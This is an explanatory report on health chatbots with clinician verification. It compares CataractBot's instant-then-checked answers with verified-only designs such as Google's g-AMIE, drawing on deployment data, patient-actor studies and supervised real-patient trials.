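# Health Chatbots with Clinician Verification: Immediate AI Answers Compared with Verified-Only Answers

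## Why a health chatbot might need a clinician, and when the clinician can step in

A health chatbot is a program that answers medical questions in ordinary language. Most new ones rely on a large language model (LLM), a system such as GPT-4 that has learned to write plausible text from vast amounts of existing text. In some, called expert-in-the-loop chatbots, a qualified person checks, corrects or supplies the answers as part of normal use. Suppose a patient asks one of these chatbots when they can wash their hair after cataract surgery. Its developers have to decide what the patient sees before the expert responds.

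Cataract surgery replaces the clouded lens of the eye with an artificial one, and surgeons want patients to keep soap and tap water out of the healing eye for a while. At Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, patients and their attendants (usually relatives) could ask about this on CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot that Microsoft researchers built with the hospital. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) followed 318 users over 24 weeks. When asked about hair washing, the bot answered that the patient could "take a head bath" (Indian English for washing the hair) 10 days after surgery. One doctor marked that answer accurate and complete, but another rejected it and wrote that the patient should ideally wait two weeks.

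In CataractBot's hybrid design, the patient gets the AI's answer at once, marked unverified, and a clinician confirms or corrects it later. The patient reads "10 days" about nine seconds after asking. A doctor reviews the answer when free, on average two hours and forty minutes later, and the patient then learns whether the doctor confirmed it or changed it to two weeks. The verification delay is the time from question to confirmation or correction. In a hybrid design, most of that delay is also an unverified period, when the patient can act on an answer that no clinician has read.

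A verified-only design, which the hospital did not use, would withhold the first answer. The model could draft "10 days" just as fast, but the patient would see at most a notice that a doctor will reply. Some hours later the patient would receive one answer, "10 days" if the first doctor replied or "two weeks" if the second did, and nobody would have to retract an earlier one. Until then, the patient would have no medical answer from the hospital.

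For a question about hair washing, neither a later correction nor a delay matters much. A patient who reads "10 days" and then "two weeks" loses nothing if the correction arrives before the tenth day, and a patient who asks on the third day can wait until the evening. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) say in *CataractBot*, their account of the system and its first pilot, that they chose cataract surgery partly because the stakes were low. However, a "verified" answer is one clinician's advice, and another clinician may advise something else. In this example, two qualified surgeons gave different advice and the hospital stored both versions, so the bot went on to answer "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days".

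### How the chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model on its own answers from its training data, so its answers can be right in general but wrong for a particular hospital. The Sankara doctors told Ramjee and colleagues that they often prefer a cheaper operation through a small manual incision to phacoemulsification, the ultrasound method most common worldwide. Their patients also ask about Indian foods and ayurvedic nasal therapy. CataractBot therefore draws on a knowledge base of documents that hospital staff compiled, including the consent form, lists of frequent questions, and instructions for before and after the operation.

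The technique for using it is retrieval-augmented generation. Software first cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a patient asks a question, the software converts it the same way and looks for the three passages with the closest numbers. GPT-4 then receives the question and those passages, with an instruction to write its answer from them. If the passages do not contain the answer, the patient gets a fixed "I don't know" reply. For the hair question, a good search would find any post-operative instructions on bathing, and the model would only have to put them into a sentence.

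The chatbot can still give wrong answers. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot*, the journal version of the larger study, define a hallucination as something the model adds that the passages do not contain. They found only five. In one case, a patient typed the single word "Reports?" and the bot replied that the test reports had already gone to the surgical team, which it had no way of knowing. Five is very few for nearly 2,000 messages, but the definition is narrow because it excludes answers copied faithfully from a bad document. During the pilot, the surgeon in charge of the knowledge base approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three people before the team corrected it. The team had chosen GPT-4 in May 2023. Today's much stronger models would presumably invent less, but they would still have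 passed on the wrong number.

Incomplete answers were much more common than false ones. When doctors corrected medical answers in the larger deployment, they added information about two-thirds of the time and fixed a factual error in about 8% of cases. Many of the additions supplied answers where the bot had replied that it did not know.

CataractBot has no access to patients' medical records, by design, because language models can memorise personal data and leak it. Ten days may be sound advice for most people but too soon for someone whose eye is healing badly, and nothing in three general passages would reveal the difference. The doctor's check only partly makes up for this, because the checking doctor sees the question, the bot's answer and some demographic details. One doctor in the pilot complained of not even knowing which patients were diabetic. The operating surgeon may remember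 the patient, but a colleague who steps in has often never met them.

Since July 2026, people in the United States have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT and get answers that take their medications and test results into account, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company adds that connected records may be incomplete or out of date, and that ChatGPT can still make mistakes.

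The system replies "I don't know" rather than guess. Sachdeva and colleagues found that it gave this reply to about 9% of medical questions and 23% of logistical ones, such as those about appointments or insurance. Gaps in the knowledge base caused 37.5% of these replies. Another 29% came from questions that nobody could answer without the patient's file, such as which sugar level to maintain before surgery, and about 22% came from questions that were too unclear or fragmentary to answer. The reply cannot mislead people about their eyes, but it does annoy them. One attendant in the pilot asked whether the anaesthesia would be general or local and received this reply. The attendant would have preferred to hear that 99% of the hospital's cataract operations use local anaesthesia, an answer that didn't require the patient's file.

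### The points at which a clinician can act

Clinicians can first step in before any patient asks a question, by writing the source documents and testing the system. Microsoft's *HealthBots* page describes chatbots for cataracts, cancer and diabetic eye disease, all of which use knowledge bases that clinicians supplied. Before the CataractBot pilot, a doctor and a patient coordinator (the staff member who handles scheduling and general guidance) recorded 153 questions that patients asked over a week. They graded the bot's answers, improved the documents where the answers fell short, and went through the whole process three times. This work takes little effort for its benefit, since one better paragraph on bathing helps every later patient, but nobody checks the individual answers. In the commercial health chatbots that Ramjee and colleagues reviewed, doctors were involved only at this stage.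 Similarly, physicians help OpenAI write test cases and try the product before release, and the company then encourages users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their own provider.

A clinician can also monitor the conversation as it happens. OT (2024), a British optometry magazine, reported on a trial in which an AI assistant named Dora telephoned 202 patients about three weeks after routine cataract surgery while an ophthalmologist supervised in real time. Dora's job was to ask questions and, according to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *Artificial intelligence can enhance patient care after cataract surgery*, to pick out the replies that a doctor needed to review. Live supervision lets the doctor step in before the call ends, but it also occupies a doctor for the whole of every call. That is reasonable in a trial, but in daily use it would defeat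 much of the purpose of having an AI make the calls.

Live supervision is synchronous, meaning the human is present while the patient is still in the conversation. In asynchronous messaging, such as email, each side writes when it suits them. Ramjee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that doctors and patients both tend to prefer asynchronous texts to instant calls, even though texts don't give them immediate feedback. In CataractBot, the model replies synchronously and the doctor asynchronously. The remaining arrangements differ mainly in what they let the model do before the doctor responds.

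If the clinician approves each answer before release, the model's text is only a draft. American hospitals already do this with patient portals, the secure websites where patients write to their doctors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians did not use the drafts much and edited nearly all of those they did use, and it is not clear that the drafts saved time. For patients, this is the verified-only design, in which they get no medical answer until a clinician has approved it. In *Talk2Care*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) went further and did not have the model draft answers at all. Their voice assistant interviews older patients at home about a symptom or a recent operation and summarises the conversation for a nurse or other provider, who gives all the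 advice.

In the hybrid design, which CataractBot uses, doctors check the chatbot's answers after patients receive them. The doctors read the same material and do much the same work as they would before release, but any mistake they find has already reached the patient.

The last option is selective review, in which clinicians see only some of the questions. In its simplest form, the AI answers whatever it can, and a person takes the questions to which it replies "I don't know". This saves the most labour, but it depends on the system detecting when it cannot answer reliably. The invented reply about test reports would have been sent and never corrected, because the bot did not flag any doubt about it. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a study of how doctors revise AI-written answers, suggests a more cautious variant in which nurse educators or patient counsellors check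 every answer and pass only the high-risk or ambiguous ones to physicians. In this report, a high-risk question is one to which a wrong or late answer could cause serious harm.

A single system can involve clinicians at several of these points. At Sankara, clinicians wrote the documents, checked the answers after release, supplied answers the bot lacked, and added their corrections to the knowledge base.

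### How many people ask, and how long a clinician takes to reply

Most people who ask a chatbot health questions use a general one, with no clinician assigned to read the answer. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. The most common reason, given by 28% of all adults, was to get information quickly, and 15% use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among people aged 65 and over, 17% use chatbots for health, which matters here because CataractBot's patients were 64 on average. *Poll* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that 32% had turned to AI for health information in the past year, and most of them wanted quick advice. Worldwide, more than 300 million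 people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT by OpenAI's count, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

Doctors reply more slowly than chatbots, though perhaps not as slowly as one might expect. Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, analysed 1.27 million message threads that patients opened with their primary care practices at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital network in Massachusetts. For patients who preferred English, 97% of the sample, the median first reply took four hours, and a quarter of first replies took more than 20 hours. About 68% of their threads received a reply within one business day. Only a third ever received one from the patient's own doctor, since nurses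 and other staff screen the messages and answer many themselves. Patients who preferred Spanish waited a median of 8.4 hours. The data come from a well-resourced network in 2021, during the pandemic, so they are a rough guide to other places and to 2026.

The pressure may have grown. *The Role of Measurement in Identifying High-Intensity Secure Message Senders* describes message volume rising substantially year after year, while staffing and billing rules have not kept up and clinicians clear their inboxes outside working hours. The Sankara surgeons, who may see about 50 patients and perform about 10 cataract operations in a day, also had little time. Their mean of two hours and forty minutes looks respectable next to the Massachusetts median, although a mean and a median are not strictly comparable.

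A patient whose question needs a clinician should expect to wait for hours, while a chatbot can answer in seconds. People disagree about whether patients are better off with an unchecked answer during those hours or with none. Those who favour selective review also question whether a clinician has to see every answer. Ramjee and colleagues, who built the hybrid version, suggested that future researchers compare it with a verified-only version, and thought that the slower, verified-only design might suit high-risk uses such as cancer treatment. The 24-week deployment that followed did not make this comparison, because it had no control group and every user got the hybrid.

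## The case for answering at once and checking afterwards

Before building CataractBot, Ramjee and colleagues interviewed four ophthalmologists and two patient coordinators at Sankara in July and August 2023. The coordinators said that patients phoned them repeatedly, sometimes about scheduling and sometimes with medical questions to pass on to the doctor. Doctors could be in surgery for hours, so answers were often slow, and in the meantime patients asked friends or looked online. The team considered showing patients only verified answers, but decided to show answers before they were verified because hospital staff expected that delays would send patients back to the phone and the internet.

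This argument rests on a guess about what patients do while they have no answer. If they wait quietly for the doctor, withholding the AI's answer costs them only time. If they search the web or ask a cousin who had the operation in another city, they end up with an unchecked answer anyway, and probably a worse one. A general web page may not even describe the operation that the surgeon at Sankara is planning, whereas CataractBot at least draws on the hospital's own documents. One doctor in the pilot made much the same point, saying that without the bot patients might have turned to Google and followed bad advice. (That doctor was also the surgeon in charge of the knowledge base, and so one of the paper's authors.)

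In 2026, a patient who is kept waiting can ask a general chatbot, so withholding an answer is even less likely to keep them away from unchecked advice than it was in 2023. But that advice is probably better than what a web search offered then, so the hospital's bot prevents less harm by answering first.

Speed also matters because some answers are useful only for a short time. One attendant in the pilot had to give eye drops every two hours, and pointed out that if the reply to a question about the drops took longer than that, "the purpose is defeated". In the 24-week deployment, Sachdeva and colleagues found that people asked more questions on the day before surgery than on any other day, including 38% of all logistical questions. Pilot users asked before surgery whether to eat and whether to take blood thinners on the day, and an answer to either is useless once the operation has started.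 But a wrong answer about blood thinners could also do serious harm, so it is not always safe to give an unchecked answer to an urgent question.

According to Sachdeva and colleagues, hospital staff never responded to 131 of the 1,797 answers that the bot sent them for checking. Forty-eight of these were "I don't know" replies, and the other 83 were real answers, nearly all about logistics. The people who asked those 83 questions kept an answer marked with a question mark in the hybrid design, but would have received nothing in a verified-only one. Fewer answers might have gone unchecked in a verified-only system, since coordinators might have tried harder if they knew that somebody was waiting with no answer.

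There is little evidence that instant answers prevent phone calls and web searches. Six staff members predicted that they would, and three of them later checked answers in the pilot. Seven pilot participants said the bot saved them a call or a visit, and one of them complained that the hospital's phone "is always busy", but nobody counted calls or searches with and without the bot. Some users still went to Google to double-check an urgent answer that no doctor had verified yet.

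Ramjee and colleagues also say that their framework complies with OpenAI's usage policy, which at the time did not allow tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional. A hybrid design might not meet a strict reading of that policy, because the review comes after the advice. But an answer written from general documents, without access to the patient's file, is hardly tailored.

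### How a question passes through CataractBot

A patient or attendant sends a WhatsApp message, typed or spoken, in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil or Telugu. Microsoft's language software turns speech into text and translates it into English where necessary. GPT-4 then classifies the message as a medical question, a logistical question, small talk or other. The system responds to small talk conversationally. For a medical or logistical question, it finds the three closest passages in the knowledge base, and GPT-4 writes an answer from them or gives the "I don't know" reply. The user receives the answer in their own language, with a recording if they sent a voice message. A question-mark icon shows that no one has verified the answer. Three related questions appear below it, which the user can tap instead of typing.

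The sorting also determines who checks the answer. Logistical questions go to a patient coordinator, and medical ones go to the surgeon who will operate on that patient. The surgeon gets a WhatsApp message with the question, the bot's answer, the patient's demographic details and the names of the documents the bot used. The surgeon then responds to "Is the answer accurate and complete?" by pressing one of three buttons, "Yes", "No" or "Send to Patient Coordinator".

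The designers meant the third button for questions that the model had sorted wrongly. Sachdeva and colleagues looked at 60 questions that staff had redirected and found that the model had sorted them all correctly. Doctors were using the button to hand over easy medical questions, such as which light meal to eat before surgery.

If the surgeon taps "Yes", a green tick replaces the question mark, and a separate message tells the patient that the answer is verified. If the surgeon taps "No", the patient sees a red cross and a request to wait for a corrected answer. The surgeon then types the correction, in any form. Ho and Jain demonstrate this with the hair-washing question in *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, a Microsoft talk. The bot's first answer is three days. The doctor rejects it and types little more than a "2" and a "w". GPT-4 combines this with the original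 answer into a polite sentence advising the patient to wait two weeks, which the patient receives with a green tick.

Ramjee and colleagues left out a second round of checking to reduce the doctors' work, so once the model has merged a doctor's correction into an answer, the green tick appears on wording that no doctor has read. Some of the pilot's experts were unsure whether the bot had interpreted their corrections correctly. The risk seems small, since Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 randomly chosen corrections and found that the model had merged all of them properly. Still, when a correction is as short as "2 w", the model has to supply most of the sentence.

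Surgeons operate two or three days a week and rarely check their phones on those days. If nobody has verified an answer after three hours, the system also sends it to a second, "escalation" doctor, and the first doctor to reply decides the verification. Both doctors get a reminder after six hours, as well as a list at 8 am, noon and 4 pm of everything that has been pending for longer than that. The same arrangement applies to coordinators. In the pilot, escalation experts supplied more than a third of all verifications.

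The last step happens overnight. At 8 pm a senior surgeon receives a spreadsheet of questions and corrected answers, selects those that would help other patients, and edits them where necessary. The surgeon leaves out answers that concern only one person, such as when to arrive for surgery. At 3 am the system adds the approved answers to a document in the knowledge base that GPT-4 is instructed to prioritize.

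This nightly update is an important part of the builders' case. A correction may reach one patient hours late, but the next patient who asks should get it within seconds. In the 24-week deployment, the share of answers that experts accepted rose from about 66% in the first four weeks to 85% in the last four. The update can also create disagreements. When an attendant asked whether the patient could use a sewing machine after the operation, the operating doctor replied that it was better to wait a month. The senior surgeon changed this to "around 3 weeks" before storing it, so the attendant's verified answer differed from the one in the knowledge base for everyone else.

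The team has released the code as Microsoft's open-source platform *BYOeB* (Build Your Own expert Bot). Developers supply the documents, the instructions for the model and their choice of GPT model, and the platform provides the WhatsApp connection, translation, escalation, reminders and nightly update. It is meant for law as well as medicine. In *DILBot*, a set of slides about the project, Jain promises a working bot in 10 minutes, presumably not counting the time needed to persuade doctors to check the answers. Microsoft states that an expert needs to verify every response. The software can remind experts to check answers but cannot make them do so, and 131 answers at Sankara went unchecked.

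### The pilot and the 24-week deployment

Two studies supply nearly all the published evidence on CataractBot. Their designs differ in ways that affect how far to trust each of them.

| | Pilot | 24-week deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2023 to January 2024 | December 2023 to May 2024 |
| Users | 49 (19 patients, 30 attendants) | 318 (154 patients, 164 attendants) |
| Messages | 343 | 1,992 |
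| Experts | 4 doctors, 2 coordinators | 5 doctors, 2 coordinators |
| Who introduced the bot | A researcher | Patient coordinators |
| Evidence | Message logs, interviews, usability form | Message logs |

In the pilot, a researcher stationed at the hospital showed each family how the bot worked, explained the icons and had them ask a trial question. People could use it until a week after the operation, and it prompted them twice a day to ask a question. The same researcher interviewed 22 of the 31 families on the day of surgery and 10 of them a week later. Ramjee and colleagues report that 77% of those who filled in the usability form found the answers useful, appropriate and informative, and that 91% would use the bot again.

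People tend to be polite to a researcher who has just spent time helping them, especially at the hospital where they are about to have an operation. Sachdeva and colleagues gave this kind of bias as one reason for running the larger study without interviews. In that study, coordinators enrolled people at the end of the normal pre-surgery appointment and the bot sent only five reminders in total, which gives a better picture of ordinary use. However, it's impossible to tell from message logs whether somebody followed an unverified answer, or whether they would otherwise have phoned the hospital. The larger study also comes from the same team, so it isn't independent, and the journal article declares a potential conflict of interest for anyone associated with Microsoft Research India or the hospital.

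The larger study also shows that many people don't want instant answers, or at least not from a bot. The coordinators enrolled 550 people, and 232 never sent a message. Some of them had a relative who used the bot for both, but in 86 patient-attendant pairs neither person used it. In the pilot, eight of the 49 people hardly used the bot, and most of those eight said the staff had already answered their questions in person. Instant answers are most useful to people who leave the consultation with questions or think of some later.

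Both studies used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably be better at handling the garbled and unfinished questions that led to many of the "I don't know" replies. The findings about people should stay valid for longer, because a newer model does not make surgeons less busy, and patients will presumably still ask most of their questions the day before the operation.

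### What else users and doctors liked

Several people in the pilot valued being able to ask questions without embarrassment. One attendant caring for a patient with high cholesterol and a history of heart surgery said that the doctor "would make faces" at questions about food, whereas the bot did not. Ten participants used the bot to go back over things staff had told them in person, which they had forgotten or only half understood. Five relied on it entirely because they knew nobody who had had the operation and were not used to searching online.

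A more troubling example comes from a sister project, *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025), which offers a chatbot to India's community health workers, known as ASHAs, with their supervisors acting as the experts. Jain quotes an ASHA who, in a chaotic crowd, gave a three-month-old baby a vaccine meant for a six-month-old. She felt unable to tell her supervisor, so she asked the bot, which said it was fine, and she relaxed. The bot did get her to ask a question she would otherwise have kept to herself. But once she had a comforting answer, she had little reason to tell anyone who could examine the baby, so the baby's safety depended on the answer being right.

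The benefit to shy users also doesn't depend much on speed. At Sankara the surgeon reads every medical question along with the patient's details, so the doctor still knows what users asked, though they don't have to see the doctor's reaction. A chatbot that released only verified answers would spare them that reaction just as well.

The same is true of language. One attendant said that his father could use the bot without help because it supported Tamil. In the pilot, patients who chose an Indian language sent 26 voice messages and typed 8, while those who chose English sent no voice messages. One doctor thought that the bot "can do wonders" for less educated patients who don't speak English.

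The larger study gives this hope little support. About 84% of users chose English, and voice messages made up only 5% of the total. More than a quarter of spoken questions got an "I don't know" because of transcription or translation errors. People with a university degree asked about six questions each and those with less schooling about four, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The team has since worked on the language problem, partly because of its experience with the ASHAs. Ho and Jain report that the standard translation software turned "Antara tika", a contraceptive, into "Antarctica". The team now uses a GPT model to translate, with a note that the question comes from a health worker.

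The doctors mainly liked being able to reply when it suited them. They checked answers throughout the day, with small peaks between 4 and 5 pm, when most clinics and operations had finished, and between 1 and 2 pm, over lunch. About a fifth of the checking happened in those two hours. One doctor said that an answer took 15 to 20 seconds and was much easier than replying to email, though this was again the doctor who co-wrote the paper. Another kept mobile data off except during breaks.

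This benefit depends on the hybrid design more than the others do. A surgeon can feel fairly comfortable leaving a question until lunch if the patient already has a reasonable answer. In a verified-only system, the patient would have no answer all morning, and the hospital would have to pay for extra cover or accept the delay. Even in the hybrid system, the convenience had drawbacks. Five of the six experts used their personal WhatsApp accounts, which mixed work with home life, and one doctor with more than 5,000 unread messages sometimes missed the bot's requests.

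### Deployments since 2024

CataractBot has grown well beyond the two studies. Ramjee and colleagues reported a little over 500 users in an early count. By 2025, Jain reported more than 1,800 patients and attendants at three Sankara hospitals, in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Jaipur, and over 7,500 questions. Ho and Jain later reported more than 3,000 patients and 10,000 questions, with over 20 doctors checking answers. These totals come from the system's builders, but they suggest that the hospitals find it worth keeping and that doctors outside the original group are willing to check answers, which a pilot with six experts could not establish.

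Jain also reports that experts now tap "Yes" for more than 90% of answers, up from 75% in the 24-week deployment. The answers may have improved, doctors may be checking less carefully, or both. The system now also offers some patients an answer that a doctor approved for an earlier, similar question. If the match is good, those patients don't have to rely on an unverified answer while they wait for a doctor to check it.

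The team has built two more bots for patients. OncoBot, a joint project with Kasturba Medical College in Manipal, is for people having surgery for head and neck cancer. DRBot, which Microsoft developed with Sankara, is for people receiving treatment for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina. Microsoft Research's *Healthcare Research at MSR India* (2023, updated May 2026) lists both alongside CataractBot and describes them as answering questions about preparation, procedures and recovery. The team has not published results for either.

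Results from OncoBot would be especially useful. Ramjee and colleagues suggested that cancer treatment might call for verified answers only, yet OncoBot runs on the same platform as CataractBot, which normally shows the unverified answer first. Ho and Jain mention no exception for cancer patients. In *Editing with AI*, the builders still want doctors to verify every AI-written answer. If OncoBot does show answers at once, they have apparently decided that cancer patients, too, are better off with an unchecked answer than with none, or at least that this is worth trying. Data on how often its doctors reverse an answer, and what patients did in the meantime, would test the hybrid design where mistakes do far more harm than bad advice about when to wash one's hair.

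Outside this family of bots, systems in which a clinician later checks every instant answer seem to be rare. Counsel Health, an American company, comes fairly close. HIT Consultant (2025) says its service answers any health concern instantly, with physicians stepping in for diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals. The chatbot has been free since October 2025, and according to Fierce Healthcare's *Counsel Health expands primary AI care model to include lifestyle, chronic conditions*, users can pay $29 for follow-up care if it recommends a physician. Counsel's founders evidently agree with the Sankara team that people want immediate answers. But if the chatbot doesn't refer a user to a physician, no physician may ever see the answer, so this is closer to selective review.

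In India, Christian Medical College Vellore is leading the development of BandhuCare, a multilingual AI companion for patients between hospital visits. *Between Appointments*, an article from partner institute IIIT Hyderabad, gives examples of questions cancer patients there ask every day, such as why their throat still burns and whether their voice will return. BandhuCare is meant to answer such questions, record symptoms and help clinicians understand what happened since the last visit. A clinician who reads about a burning throat in those records may well act on it, but that is different from checking what the AI told the patient.

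## The case for releasing nothing until a clinician has approved it

When a clinician must approve every answer before release, patients can't act on the errors the clinician catches. Suppose someone asks on the evening before surgery whether to take their blood thinner in the morning, and the chatbot gets it wrong. In a hybrid design, the patient may have taken or skipped the tablet before any doctor reads the exchange, and a correction at noon would come too late. In a verified-only design, the doctor corrects the draft before the patient sees it.

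Unchecked answers can also upset people without physically harming them. Ramjee and colleagues report that experts in the CataractBot pilot marked 29.4% of the bot's medical and logistical answers as incorrect, though some of those marks may reflect high standards for tone and structure. One attendant read in an answer from the bot that a cough on the day of surgery was dangerous because it raises the pressure in the eye. The doctor then said that coughing was completely fine. The attendant complained that the bot had "unnecessarily alarmed me", which a verified-only bot would have avoided.

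Approval before release also means that a licensed clinician is accountable for each piece of advice. If the advice is bad, the patient can ask that clinician about it, and a medical regulator can investigate them. In a hybrid design, no clinician is accountable for an answer until it is verified, and Sankara's staff never checked 83 of the real answers. The hospital is still responsible for running the chatbot, but no clinician has judged that the unverified advice suits the patient.

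The bot keeps a permanent written record of what doctors tell patients, which made the pilot's experts "somewhat nervous". One doctor felt they had to be "very lawyer-like" in case an answer caused them trouble later. Doctors would probably be even more careful, and slower, if nothing could go out without their approval.

Ramjee and colleagues suggested verified-only answers for cancer treatment because users there "may value verified accuracy over immediacy", but this was a guess, since they had no data from cancer patients. The suggestion makes sense for questions such as whether a herbal supplement is safe with a chemotherapy drug, where a wrong answer could do lasting damage and a day's wait usually does none. It makes much less sense for a fever during chemotherapy, which can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection. A verified-only cancer chatbot would need at least one instruction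 that doctors had approved in advance, telling patients with such a fever to get urgent care at once.

### Guardrailed AMIE: questions now, advice later

A chatbot can start helping a patient immediately, even if a clinician must approve its answer before the patient sees it. Google's experimental consultation chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), can interview a patient, work out what might be wrong and propose what to do about it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which interviews the patient immediately but leaves the advice to a physician. It may not give "individualized medical advice", meaning a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to that patient, whether for a drug,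 test, referral or lifestyle change.

The interview has three phases. The chatbot first asks about the main complaint, past illnesses, medications and family history until it can list possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis). It then asks narrower questions to distinguish between them, and updates the list at every turn without showing it to the patient. Finally, it summarises the patient's account, invites corrections and last questions, and explains that an overseeing physician will receive the transcript.

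The developers instructed the model not to give advice, but worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model built to be helpful may give one, so a second AI agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. The agent revises any reply that contains individual advice, making at most three attempts per turn to avoid delaying the conversation. When one patient asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said that it could not provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

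After the interview, another agent turns the transcript into a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and findings), Assessment (the likely diagnoses) and Plan (tests, treatment and follow-up). It also drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft on one screen, which the team designed with help from 10 outpatient doctors. The physician can edit the note and the draft before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

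A verified-only CataractBot could ask about diabetes and medications as soon as a question arrived, so the doctor would have this information when approving the answer. That would have helped at Sankara, where one doctor complained of not knowing which patients were diabetic. But these questions would be a nuisance to a patient who only asked about washing their hair.

It's not always clear what counts as individual advice. While developing the system, Vedadi and colleagues had three raters label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, and the raters agreed with each other 80% of the time. In the later study, g-AMIE told a patient who had reported a blood pressure reading that a more detailed log would help, "but for now, that's fine". This could be a comment on the log or reassurance about the blood pressure.

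### The study with patient actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a randomised, blinded study in which actors played patients from 60 written scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who in the United States often work under a physician's oversight). Each human group had 20 clinicians, who had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote their own notes and draft messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians graded the results.

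| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message released, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |

An AI grader scored the diagnoses in the second row against the scenario's known answer. In the 10% of g-AMIE interviews that did not pass the first test, the grading physician suspected individual advice but was never certain of it. The early-career physicians definitely gave individual advice in 15% of their interviews. Before the overseeing physician had agreed to anything, one of them told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that blood tests were on the way and that adjusting the dose was important.

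These comparisons overstate how well g-AMIE performs relative to physicians. Physicians learn to form and discuss a diagnosis while taking the history, and these physicians had no training in withholding it or in consulting by typing. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how clinicians perform in ordinary practice.

Comparing g-AMIE's work before and after the physician's edits is more useful for choosing between hybrid and verified-only designs, because a hybrid design would have shown the patient the unedited version. The overseeing physicians thought about 40% of the sections they read needed clinically significant changes. However, the independent graders found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after editing. In g-AMIE's cases, the edits made the diagnoses better in fewer than 7% of scenarios and worse in about 22%. Graders approved of the overseeing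 physician's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, though this was more than the 40% and 28% in the two human groups. Their usual reason for disapproving was that the physician had edited the message badly.

This is a problem for the verified-only design, which accepts a delay to get a better answer. The result might partly reflect how the study was run. The overseeing physicians had no training in the task and could not contact the patient, and some of their edits were for billing or for other doctors, which a grader focused on the diagnosis would not reward. The physicians often added advice to seek more urgent care, and they consistently removed details the AI had invented. Their editing improved follow-up recommendations but tended to make the choice of tests worse.

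Average quality may also be the wrong measure, because a check before release is most valuable for the rare message that would seriously hurt someone, and 60 scenarios are too few to contain many of those. In one case, g-AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician would probably have to compare the note with the transcript to catch this.

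Vedadi and colleagues also report that overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation. This comparison had no control group, because the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study. Physicians in that study also consulted by typing, and they may be quicker when talking to a patient in person. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases because its notes were much longer, and overseeing physicians said in interviews that the work took considerable effort. The 40% figure also doesn't measure how long a patient would wait for an answer, which could be hours even if the review itself takes five minutes.

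The study has other limits. The patients were actors who knew they were not ill, the scenarios had known answers, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the work. The researchers told the overseeing physicians to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient, but nobody could sue them. G-AMIE also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old. A current model would probably write better drafts, leaving physicians even less to improve. It could also observe the patient over video. In a small simulated pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE scored 70% on observing and examining patients over video, compared with 43% by text, according to an automated grader.

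### AMIE with real patients and a doctor watching

Google has also tested AMIE with real patients, and in that study AMIE did tell them what might be wrong. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited people with upcoming urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient discussed their complaint with AMIE by text. AMIE then presented some possible diagnoses and, on request, next steps to discuss with their doctor.

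A physician watched every chat with AMIE live over a video call while the patient shared their screen. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if AMIE caused the patient significant distress, if the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Right after the chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. AMIE answered at once, as in a hybrid design, but its answers went unverified for only a few minutes.

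Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 then attended their appointment. Supervisors never stopped a chat. According to the paper's March 2026 version, they made remarks to three patients. They checked one for symptoms of a possible emergency, which the patient did not have, clarified for another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that the third patient's operation was still in the future, when it had already taken place. *The Lancet* has since published the study, as Google announced in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

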